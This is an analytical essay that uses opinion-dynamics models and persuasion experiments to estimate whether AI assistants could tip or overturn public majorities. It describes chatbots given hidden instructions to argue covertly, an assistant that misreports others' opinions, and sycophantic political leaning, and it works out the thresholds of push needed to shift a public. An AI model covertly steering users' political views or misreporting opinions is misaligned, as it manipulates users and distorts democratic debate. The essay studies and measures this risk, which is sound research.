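One might expect contrarians to counteract a tie-breaking tilt, since they pull opinion back towards an even split. In *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, Galam finds that they can amplify it instead. For each tilt there is a critical contrarian share at which the tipping point disappears. Beyond it, and as long as contrarians are a minority, the favoured side wins whatever the starting split. The table combines his critical values for groups of four with the tipping points from the formula above:

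| Ties that go to A | Tipping point without contrarians | Critical contrarian share | A's share at the critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 60% | 42.7% | 11.4% | 84% |
| 70% | 36.2% | 9.0% | 89% |
| 80% | 30.8% | 7.4% | 92% |
| 90% | 26.6% | 6.4% | 93% |
| 100% | 23.2% | 5.5% | 94% |

Contrarians erode a majority for B, which creates more tied groups, most of which go to A. They erode majorities for A too, but the ties help A recover. In one of Galam's examples, 80% of ties go to A and 10% of people are contrarians. Support for A then settles at 89%, even if it starts near zero. With a weaker tilt, a tipping point remains, but contrarians still lower it in A's favour. When 55% of ties go to A, we find that adding 10% contrarians lowers the tipping point from 46.3% to 42.5%.

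When people discuss in pairs, even 1% contrarians are enough to bring the population to the same outcome whatever its starting split, but the winning margin can be small. With 10% contrarians and 55% of ties going to A, Galam's equation for pairs gives A about 60%. The figure is 86% for groups of four when the population starts evenly split, because larger groups also amplify majorities and pairs do not.

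Galam concludes that public debate is rarely as democratic as people expect, because the starting majority doesn't affect the outcome for most combinations of tilt and contrarian share. Those combinations fill most of the area on his diagrams, but that area includes populations made up mostly of contrarians and groups that always resolve ties the same way. His conclusion would describe real debates only if they were spread evenly over the area, and he offers no measurements of where they lie. The more useful finding is that a fairly small tilt and contrarian share, such as 60% and 12%, are enough to determine the winner regardless of the starting majority.

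### Uniform pressure in other models

The claim that an infinitesimal pressure can determine everyone's choice has its clearest derivation in Galam's 2025 paper on distorted polarization. The paper does not use discussion groups. Each person chooses +1 or −1 and benefits from making the same choice as the people they interact with. An outside pressure P adds a small benefit to choosing +1. After replacing individual contacts with an average, Galam writes the population's total benefit as

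U = γ(C² − N) + PC

Here C is the sum of all choices, N is the number of people and γ measures how much they value agreement. Without pressure, the benefit is greatest when everyone makes the same choice, whether +1 or −1. Any positive pressure P, however small, makes unanimous +1 better than unanimous −1 by 2PN.

This argument compares final states and does not show that a population will reach the better one. In the same averaged treatment, a person's incentive to choose +1 is P plus a group pressure of γC. If most people already choose −1, the group pressure is negative and outweighs a small P. The tipping point is C = −P/γ, which approaches an even split as P approaches zero. So, as in the majority model, an infinitesimal pressure decides the outcome from an exactly even start, and a minority needs pressure proportional to its deficit.

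Galam applies the pressure before people start to influence one another, when it meets the least resistance. He also recognises that his calculation removes chance by averaging. It implies that pressure on a single person can determine the choice of a whole population. He expected simulations to weaken this result, and they did when he placed people on a grid where each interacts only with neighbours. He adds that a tiny uniform pressure may take little effort, but applying it to every member of a group can be "quite demanding". A widely used assistant would make it easier to reach everyone.

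A constant outside influence also removes the sharp threshold at which contrarians eliminate the majority. *Contrarian Majority rule model with external oscillating propaganda and individual inertias* (Gimenez, Reinaudi and colleagues, 2023) studies propaganda that makes people more likely to follow a local majority when it agrees with the propaganda and less likely when it does not. A parameter called temperature controls how often people go against the majority. Without propaganda, the population's majority disappears at a temperature of about 1.24, where people go against the local majority one time in six, the same threshold as in Galam's original model.

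They then simulated a thousand people, starting from an even split, under constant propaganda of two different strengths. The majority shrank gradually as the temperature rose and never vanished at a definite threshold. Stronger propaganda left a larger majority at every temperature. For the weaker propaganda, their equation implies that the favoured side still has about 75% at the temperature where the majority would disappear without propaganda. Even the weaker propaganda is not a tiny influence, since in the terms used here it amounts to a push of about 4.5% with 15% contrarians.

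When the shared influence is weak, the favoured side does not win from every starting point. With the weaker propaganda and a temperature of 0.5, the equation of Gimenez and colleagues for constant propaganda has three real solutions, and the middle one is a tipping point at about 48%. Their simulations of constant propaganda could not show this tipping point because they all started at 50%, on the favoured side of it. Gimenez and colleagues state that the equation has only one real solution, and Forgerini and colleagues say the same of theirs whenever the propaganda is not evenly balanced, but neither claim holds for weak influences.

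## Could the same bias overturn an established majority, and how suddenly?

A small push decides an even split because there is no majority to resist it. When B has an established majority, discussion wins back most of the people the assistant has just moved to A. B loses its majority only if the push exceeds a threshold, which is 11.1% per round without contrarians and much lower with them. The final outcome changes abruptly at this threshold, from a majority for B to a majority for A, although opinion may take a long time to shift.

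### Two meanings of "sudden"

Opinion can shift a long way in a few rounds. A slight increase in the bias can also make the final outcome jump, even if the population takes many rounds to reach it. The majority model can produce either effect without the other.

An evenly split population shows the first kind. With a push of 1% and no contrarians, A gains six points in the first five rounds and about 35 in the next five, reaching 91%. The push stays at 1% throughout, so the acceleration comes from discussion. No event turns opinion around the eighth round, though someone following the polls might look for one.

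The second kind appears when everyone starts with B. Without contrarians, the update equation has an exact solution for the share at which A settles. As a derivation,

p = [1 − √(9 − 8/(1 − h))]/4

A push of 1% leaves A with 1% of the population, a push of 5% with 6%, a push of 10% with 17%, and a push of 11% with 22%. At a push of one ninth, or 11.1%, the square root is zero and A has 25%. Above that, the formula has no real solution, so the population has no resting point short of unanimous A. Raising the push from 11.0% to 11.2% raises A's final share from 22% to 100%.

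### The threshold when there are contrarians

To include contrarians, let g = (1 − h)(1 − 2c), where h is the push and c the contrarian share. The equation for the lead is then

m' = h + g(3m − m³)/2

With a weak push and few contrarians, it has three resting points: an attractor where B has a majority, a tipping point, and an attractor where A has a majority. As the push rises, B's attractor and the tipping point move towards each other until they merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the slope of the update equation is exactly 1, so 3g(1 − m²)/2 = 1. B is still ahead there, which makes the lead negative:

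m = −√(1 − 2/(3g))

Substituting this into the condition m' = m gives the threshold push, as a derivation:

h = (g − 2/3)√(1 − 2/(3g))

Because g contains h, the formula usually has to be solved numerically. A's share after the jump is easier to find. The cubic equation for the resting points has no m² term, so its three solutions add up to zero. When two of them merge at −a, the third is at 2a. A's lead after the jump is therefore twice B's lead just before it.

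| Contrarians | B's majority without a push | Threshold push | A's share just below it | A's share just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 25% | 100% |
| 5% | 94% | 7.4% | 28% | 95% |
| 10% | 85% | 3.8% | 32% | 87% |
| 15% | 69% | 0.6% | 40% | 70% |
| One sixth (16.7%) | No majority | 0% | No jump | No jump |

Contrarians prevent a uniform opinion, but they also make the majority easier to overturn. They leave B's majority in every round, so discussion rebuilds a smaller lead for B and the assistant's bias has less to overcome.

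An assistant with a small influence can overturn an established majority only where contrarians have already weakened it. A push of 1% is enough only if contrarians make up slightly more than 14% of the population, and B's majority is then no larger than about 73% before the push. A push of 0.1% requires about 16.2% contrarians and can overturn a majority of about 60%.

A majority that has not yet settled is also easier to overturn. If B starts with a share b and there are no contrarians, a derivation gives the required push as

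h = 1 − 1/[b(3 − 2b)]

The push needed to overturn B's majority is 4.3% when B starts with 55%, 7.4% when it starts with 60% and 10.7% when it starts with 70%. The formula applies up to a starting share of 75%, where it gives one ninth, or about 11.1%. Larger majorities need no bigger push, because any push above one ninth reduces B's share, even from 100%, below the level from which it could recover.

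### A jump in the outcome can be slow

Just above the threshold, the population still moves very slowly through the region where B's attractor used to be. With no contrarians and a push of 12%, A rises from 0% to 22% in six rounds, but takes another ten to reach 30%. It gains a majority only in the 26th round, with 54%, and reaches 98% five rounds later. A push of 20% would give A a majority in the fifth round.

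With more contrarians, even the final stage can be gradual. Suppose B has settled at 69% with 15% contrarians, and an assistant then begins to push towards A by 1% per round. This exceeds the 0.6% threshold, so A must eventually win. Iterating the equation shows that A overtakes B after 57 rounds and never gains as much as one percentage point in a single round. Polls would show only a slow drift, even though a small change in the strength of the push, from just below the threshold to just above it, changes which opinion wins. If the push or the discussion ended after 20 rounds, A would have 39% and B's majority would still look safe.

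### The threshold in finite networks

These calculations assume an infinite population. Cruciani and colleagues prove that the threshold also exists in large finite networks if everyone has enough contacts. When people consult three contacts per round, the threshold for overturning a unanimous population is again one ninth. When the bias exceeds this threshold, the pushed opinion gains a majority within a number of rounds that does not grow with the population. The probability of this approaches certainty as the network gets larger.

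When the push is below one ninth, B keeps its majority for a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of the population size. A, the pushed opinion, must still win eventually, because unanimous A is the only state the population can never leave. But that would take an extremely unlikely run of chance events, so it has no practical meaning for a large public. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow and does not give a waiting time for a particular network. A "constant" number of rounds also need not be small, as the 26 rounds at a push of 12% show.

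The threshold rises with the number of people consulted. A derivation from the same tangency condition gives 16.5% for samples of five, and Cruciani and colleagues show that the threshold approaches one half for very large samples.

In the voter model, which has no threshold, a push of 1% would overturn a unanimous population in 69 rounds. An established majority can resist a small push only because majority rule amplifies leads, and the same amplification lets a small push decide an even split quickly. Anyone who uses the majority model to argue that a slight bias will quickly tip a divided public must also accept that a settled public will resist it.

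Cruciani and colleagues also study a bias in which anyone who asks a contact holding B has a fixed probability of hearing A instead. An assistant that misreported other people's opinions would have this effect. If everyone starts with B, the threshold is again one ninth. For smaller initial majorities, their equations imply that the two kinds of bias have different thresholds, although they describe them as the same. If 60% start with B, a misreporting probability of 5.5% is enough to overturn the majority, compared with 7.4% for a direct push.

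### Why the change outlasts the push

A push needs to last only until the population crosses the tipping point that applies without a push. In the example with no contrarians and a push of 12%, 48% of people hold A after 25 rounds. If the assistant stopped pushing then, discussion would bring everyone back to B, but if it stopped one round later, with 54% holding A, everyone would end up holding A.

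Removing the push after A has won does not restore the old majority. Without contrarians, A keeps the whole population, and only a push of more than 11.1% towards B could reverse the result. With 10% contrarians, A's share falls from 87% to 85% and stays there. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. It disappears once contrarians make up one sixth of the population, because discussion can then no longer sustain a majority for either side. With 20% contrarians, a push of 1% holds A at 54%, and opinion returns to an even split when the push ends.

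The model of Freitas and colleagues, in which people interact in pairs and can be undecided, provides an independent check. As the outside influence grows, the minority opinion at first gains little and then jumps to a large majority. That majority remains after the influence is switched off, unless the population is small and a large chance fluctuation reverses it.

Contrarians lower the threshold in this model as well. Without contrarian interactions, an outside influence that always favours A must act at least half the time to make A win from every starting point. With 10% contrarian interactions, the threshold derived from the model's equations is about 12%. Just before that point, A has roughly 10% of the population, B has two thirds and the rest are undecided. A's support then jumps to roughly 90%. Once a quarter or more of interactions are contrarian, A wins from any starting point.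 The thresholds are higher than in the majority model, so one ninth is not a universal value, but both models have a jump and hysteresis, and in both contrarians weaken the majority.

Freitas and colleagues also examine two outside influences that push in opposite directions. When the two are equally strong, it takes a smaller share of contrarian interactions to prevent a majority from forming. The paper's formula implies that this threshold falls from 25% to about 20% if outside influences act a fifth of the time. Competing sources therefore weaken an existing majority even if neither gains an advantage, and a later one-sided push would have less to overcome.

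Gimenez and colleagues simulated about a thousand people under weak propaganda that shifted from favoring A to favoring B and back every 256 rounds. At temperatures above about 1.0, where people often oppose their local majority, opinion followed the propaganda from side to side. At lower temperatures, one side usually kept its majority, though the size of that majority rose and fell.

The threshold formula explains where this change occurs. At a temperature of 1.0, which corresponds to about 10% contrarians, the strongest push in the cycle was equivalent to 4.2%, above the threshold of 3.5%. At 0.95, where the contrarian share is slightly smaller, the strongest push was 4.1%, just below the threshold of 4.2%, and opinion could stay on one side for several cycles before switching. So a public with few contrarians may not follow a reversal in what it is told, even when a public with more contrarians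 would.

### Biases that need existing supporters

The assistant considered so far sets some people's opinions regardless of what their group thinks, so it can create support for A where none exists. A bias that only helps existing supporters cannot do this.

*Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) models people who reconsider less often when they already hold the preferred opinion, A. Someone who reconsiders asks two others and adopts the majority view of the three. In one example, A's supporters reconsider at 60% of the rate of B's supporters, and A wins only if it starts with more than 37.5% support. If r is the rate for A's supporters divided by the rate for B's, the tipping point is r/(1 + r). For A to win from just above 10%, its supporters would have to reconsider one-ninth as often as B's.

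This bias shifts the tipping point and removes it only if A's supporters stop reconsidering altogether. An assistant that only reassured people who already held A could help A in a close contest but could hardly overturn a large majority against it. Under the voter model's copying rule, by contrast, the preferred opinion wins in a large population from any starting share above zero.

An assistant that only breaks ties in groups of four has the same limit, because a lone supporter is outvoted and never produces a tie. But the limit depends on what counts as an undecided group. Azhari and Muslim also simulated a model in which a person consults five others and follows them only if they are unanimous. If the five disagree, the person may adopt the media's opinion.

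When the probability that a divided group would adopt the media's opinion, A, reached about 21%, A won even if it started with 1% support. In the equations, while A is rare, each supporter is enough to divide about five groups that would otherwise be unanimous, but may also be converted by a group that is unanimous for B. A therefore grows if more than about one in five of the divided groups adopt it.

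### How many committed people would have the same effect?

A small group of people who never change their minds can also overturn a majority. Physicists call them zealots or inflexibles. Unlike contrarians, they always take the same side. The group also always has the same members, whereas the people who use an assistant vary.

Let a be the share of the population committed to A. In groups of three, a committed person holds out against the group when both other members hold B, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The update equation becomes

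p' = 3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

The change in one round then factorises, as a derivation:

p' − p = (1 − p)[2p² − (1 + a)p + a]

The solution p = 1 is unanimous A. The bracket gives B's attractor and the tipping point, but only if (1 + a)² is at least 8a. They merge when a² − 6a + 1 = 0, or

a = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 17.2%

At this threshold, 29.3% of the population holds A, including the committed people. With any more committed people, everyone ends up holding A. *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) derives the same formula and rounds the threshold to 17%. This threshold is close to the contrarian threshold of one sixth only by coincidence.

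Below the threshold, committed people persuade very few others. If 10% of the population is committed to A and everyone else starts with B, support for A settles at 11.5%. Above the threshold, the change is slow at first. In an example from Galam and Jacobs, 20% are committed to A and nobody else supports it at first. Support for A takes fifteen rounds to reach 53% and six more to reach 100%. They suggest that fifteen rounds could mean many months of public debate.

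The threshold for committed people is higher than the one ninth (11.1%) for an assistant's push because, in groups of three, people's own opinions count towards the majority, and uncommitted people hold B more often than the population as a whole. If everyone consulted three contacts and ignored their own previous opinion, the committed share would enter the equation exactly as the push does, and the threshold would also be one ninth. The difference between the two thresholds therefore depends on how much weight people give to their existing opinions.

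Recent work on zealots confirms the higher figure for people who do count their own opinion. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which the chance of adopting an opinion grows as a power q of its share of the population. With q = 2, a person in effect switches when two randomly chosen people both disagree with them, which is also what it takes to be outvoted in a group of three. The paper's formula gives exactly 3 − 2√2 (about 17%) for this case, and 25% for q = 3, where three people must disagree.

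They also calculated how long a finite population would take to become unanimous. With 100 people, q = 3 and only a few zealots, it took on the order of 10⁵⁰ rounds on average. Above the critical share of zealots, it took far fewer.

Galam and Jacobs find that a small advantage matters more when both sides have committed supporters. If 15% of the population is committed to B, A can remove B's majority with 20.5% committed, an advantage of 5.5 points. If nobody is committed to B, A needs an advantage of 17.2 points. Committed people on both sides keep the population divided, much as contrarians do, so the majority that discussion maintains is smaller. With 17% committed to A and 15% to B, B's majority survives, but the tipping point for A falls to 47%. Starting from 48%, A needs eight rounds to pass 50% and seventeen to pass 60%.

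In small populations, large shifts can happen even when neither side has an advantage. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated 100 people, with 20% committed to each side. The equations give two attractors, at about 28% and 72%, and the simulated population repeatedly switched between them by chance. Starnini and colleagues describe a related pattern across models with zealots on both sides. Below a critical number of zealots, either side can hold the majority, although the side with more zealots does so more often. Above that number, only the side with more zealots can hold it. A sudden reversal in a small community is therefore weak evidence that anyone's influence has increased.

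In *Tipping to Climate Action*, a 2025 model of climate opinion, a committed group above a critical size replaces the existing social convention with its own. The new convention remains even if the group later shrinks, because nobody is left to argue for the old view. The majority model gives the same result if there are no contrarians and nobody is committed to B.

The critical size also depends on how firmly converts hold their new view. The review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) reports that a committed minority can be smaller if the beliefs it spreads fit together well. In that model, coherent beliefs make converts less likely to change back, though they don't make the minority more persuasive. In the majority model, by contrast, a convert is as easy to outvote as anyone else.

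All these thresholds assume that larger groups have more than proportional influence. Kitching and colleagues show that when the exponent q is below 1, which gives small minorities disproportionate influence, no share of committed people can guarantee unanimity in an infinite population. They cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané with exponents of about 0.24 and 0.46, and a study of language change with an exponent of 1.31. If the lower values applied to political discussion, the population would settle at a mixture of opinions even without zealots. Discussion would then not sustain a large majority that a push or a committed minority could suddenly overturn.

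## How strongly do AI assistants move people's opinions?

A push of 0.03% per round almost always decides an evenly split country of ten million, while overturning a unanimous public takes 11.1%. These thresholds are so far apart that even a rough estimate of the push, h, is useful. To a first approximation,

h = (share of people who consult an assistant on the issue in a round) × (chance that this sets their opinion)

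For example, 5% times 10% gives an h of 0.5%. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly divide persuasion into two steps, in which people "receive" a message and then "accept" it. In most experiments, researchers pay people to have a political conversation with a chatbot, so the results measure acceptance but not how often such conversations happen.

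### What the conversion hides

Most experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and report how far the average moved. A rise of ten points could mean that a tenth of participants moved from one end of the scale to the other, or that everyone moved ten points and few changed sides. Only changes of side count in the model. The size of the effect also depends on where the group starts. A 10% chance of setting each person's opinion to A raises support for A by ten percentage points if everyone starts with B, but by only five if the group is evenly split.

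Real changes of opinion also fade. In the model, people whom the assistant has moved to A keep that view until a group outvotes them. Some of the fading in experiments may come from conversations with friends and family, which the model already represents as group votes. If so, lowering h to account for this fading would count the effect of those conversations twice.

The length of a round also affects h. If an assistant wins over 0.1% of people a week, h is about 0.1% for an issue that people discuss weekly and several times larger for one they discuss monthly, because the assistant wins over more people between discussions.

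### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and its university partners. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Four leading commercial models of the time moved people's opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

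The reported differences imply that reading a 200-word message from a model, without any conversation, moved people by about seven points. Facts also worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to supply information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. An ordinary assistant's answers are also full of information, though it doesn't normally use all of it to argue for one side.

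The institute compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The AI systems moved political opinions by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it writes. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

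In this experiment, 48% of the people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI. That probably overstates the chance that a conversation sets an opinion, since some people near the middle of the scale would have answered differently the second time anyway. Even with the least successful group of human persuaders, 24% of opponents switched, though no human group moved the average by as much as ten points.

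People move less when the choice is between well-known candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, which is still a large effect for a political campaign. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

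### A covert campaign in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes, as they do outside experiments, without having to discuss politics. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 participants entered the main experiment and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

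One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is compatible with no effect. One open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert argument did have a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

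The 21 points are a better guide than the 48% to what an open conversation can do, because they come from a comparison with people who chatted about something else. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so nearly everyone started on the other side. The chance that a conversation sets a person's opinion is therefore also roughly 21%. The same conversation moved people by an average of 0.49 points on the five-point attitude scale, or about 12% of its range. The share who changed sides was almost twice as large as this average would suggest.

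The covert campaign achieved so little partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities received more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not shift any further.

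Arguing harder would have had a downside, because even with this restraint, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Suspecting bias can also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT corrected fewer misconceptions about economic policy when people had first read that it was biased against their side.

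The experiment probably overstates everyday persuasion in some respects, since the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid for frequent use. But a company could have a larger effect by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. Even so, this is the most realistic measurement available, and the effect is far smaller than in the laboratory results.

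### The lean of an ordinary assistant

In all these experiments, someone told the model which side to take. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions. If it favors a side, it does so through the facts it selects and the words it uses, and its effect on people's opinions depends on what they would have read instead.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured this kind of lean directly. Their 1,912 American participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, either on Wikipedia or in summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's default summaries were factually accurate, but their readers had slightly more liberal opinions on related issues afterward than Wikipedia's readers. The difference was 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries with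 a deliberately liberal slant had about twice that effect.

To convert this shift into a probability of setting someone's opinion, suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and the population is evenly split. Moving everyone by 0.14 standard deviations then carries about 5.6% of the population across the midpoint. Setting each person's opinion with a probability of about 11% would have the same effect, since half of the people would already be on the favoured side. This estimate is generous, because participants answered immediately after reading and the experiment covered only two events.

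A larger set of British experiments found no such lean. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), participants researched issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. They became more progressive about the topics they researched, by almost the same amount with either tool. If the researchers had studied only chatbot users, they might have credited the chatbot with a change that came from reading about the subject.

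In another experiment, they told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side, and views still moved no more than with the standard version. This seems to conflict with the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found for the same model. The difference may be due to the task, since participants in this experiment were looking up facts and could steer the conversation, whereas those in the Hackenburg study had agreed to discuss one political position with a partner who was trying to change their mind.

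Users' own impressions don't reliably show how strongly AI assistants push opinion. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment with six models, 44% of participants said that talking to a model had changed their views on American political issues. That figure includes changes in every direction, and changes that cancel out contribute nothing to h.

An assistant's opinions may also shift towards its user's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had participants debate a version of GPT-4o that started on the opposite side. People's ratings changed by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than the 0.75 among people who just read an opposing statement and could search the web. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points, mostly towards the user's. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the humans, but an assistant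 that shifts this much towards its users is unlikely to push them all the same way.

Writing assistants can reach people who never ask about politics. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues describe two experiments with 2,582 participants. They had people write about social issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, with an assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side, and the attitudes people expressed afterwards moved towards it.

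This shows that a biased tool can shift opinions even when people do not consult it for advice, though the bias was deliberate and every participant was writing about the issue in question. Naaman, a member of the team, said in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that flipping an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That is true of a close election, but whether autocomplete could shift that many people depends on how many undecided or opposing voters write about the relevant issue with the same biased tool.

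### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect of a conversation disappears within weeks. One month after the 2025 British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. When Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Both results correspond to losing nearly a fifth of the remaining effect each week.

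If the decline continued at that rate, less than 2% of the effect would remain after five or six months. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A small part of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions therefore seems to last, though most of it fades quickly.

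Chatbots can also make people less sure of an opinion they keep. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but chatbots that argued for what people already believed did not make them more confident. The majority model does not include confidence. In real discussions, someone who has become less sure may give way more easily. If so, counting only the people who switch sides would understate the assistant's influence.

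### How many people ask about politics

About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, but few use them for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults had used them for information about the 2026 elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

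Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the general election of July 2024. About 13% had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote. Respondents also reported their sources of political information over the previous four weeks: 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

Politics plays a small part in everyday use of AI assistants. Free Systems analysed conversation records for April and May 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about a fifth.

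Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September were about elections and voting, and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. Claude's users may not be typical, since surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that about 4% of American adults had used it in the past week.

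The shares are smaller still for any single issue. On the experimental platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the war in Iran, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. If half of all adults use chatbots and each has ten conversations a week, then in a given week at most about 3.5% of adults discuss the war with a chatbot, 1.5% immigration and 0.2% abortion. The same calculation gives about 2.5% for elections, which is plausible given Pew's figure of 8% for the campaign up to mid-October.

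The people who ask may be unusually hard or easy to move. Velez and colleagues expect them to be politically engaged, with firm opinions. A reader commenting on the Free Systems article argues instead that people ask about matters on which they are still unsure. If the same people ask every week, part of the assistant's influence is also wasted on those it has already persuaded, whereas in the model it reaches a new random sample each time.

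Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that this share has risen since 2025, although 57% of those who get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

### Three estimates of the push

The following estimates apply to the incidental lean of ordinary assistants and assume one round of discussion a week. They also assume that all assistants lean the same way, so the estimates are upper limits if some lean differently.

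- **Low:** 0.2% of people consult an assistant on the issue each week, as for abortion, and it sets the opinion of 1% of them. The British comparison with search engines is compatible with this figure, and also with zero.
- **Central:** 2% consult an assistant, which is typical of a prominent issue, and it sets the opinion of 5%. That chance is about halfway between the British result and the figure derived from the history summaries.
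- **High:** 10% consult an assistant every week, more than used one for election information at any point in the American campaign up to mid-October. It sets the opinion of 10%, close to the full effect of the history summaries.

The table sets these estimates beside the model's thresholds.

| Estimate | Push per weekly round | Tipping point, no contrarians | Tipping point, 10% contrarians | Contrarians needed to overturn a settled majority |
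|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.002% | 49.998% | 49.995% | 16.6% |
| Central | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.7% | 16.2% |
| High | 1% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 14.2% |

The covert campaign gives a rough check on the central figure of 0.1%. If the number of converts from each week falls by a fifth every week afterwards, eight equal weekly pushes add up to about 4.2 times a single one. A total effect of 1 percentage point then implies a push of 0.24% per week among users, or 0.12% among all adults if half of them use chatbots. The upper end of the confidence interval, 3.7 points, would imply about 0.4% among all adults. An unintended lean need not be as strong as a deliberate campaign, so 0.1% may be somewhat high. But someone who asks about an issue gets a whole answer on it rather than a passing mention, which could make the effect stronger.

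In the model, the central push is more than enough to decide an exact tie in a country of ten million, while the low push, without contrarians, gives the favoured side only about a 57% chance. But exact ties are rare, and a central push can make up a deficit of only a fraction of a percentage point. All three estimates are well below the 11.1% needed to overturn a unanimous public.

If people discussed the issue less often, assistants would have more influence between discussions. The increase would be less than proportional, because some of the people they persuade would revert before the next discussion. With one round a month, the pushes would be about three times as large. The high estimate would then be 3%, enough to overturn a majority if slightly more than 11% of people were contrarians. Wider use could also increase the push. If half the population consulted assistants on the same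 issue every week and the chance of setting an opinion stayed at 5%, the push would be 2.5%. With about 12% contrarians, that could overturn a majority of roughly 80%.

Open persuasion is much stronger per conversation. But if each conversation set a person's opinion with a probability of 21%, more than half the population would need to have such a conversation in every round to produce a push of 11.1%. People would also have to stay as easy to persuade the tenth time as the first, which none of these experiments tested.

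## Do AI assistants push everyone in the same direction?

All three estimates of the push assumed that every assistant leans the same way. On many political issues most assistants do lean the same way, usually towards the centre-left. But the lean varies with the issue, the language and the wording of the request, and it can reverse when a user mentions their politics. Only the part of the push common to all users can tip an evenly split population, and that part is smaller than the total.

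### A common lean

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from surveys of American adults. All six scored left of centre on both quizzes. Their survey answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time, and 75–82% of the time on the 293 questions that most divide the parties.

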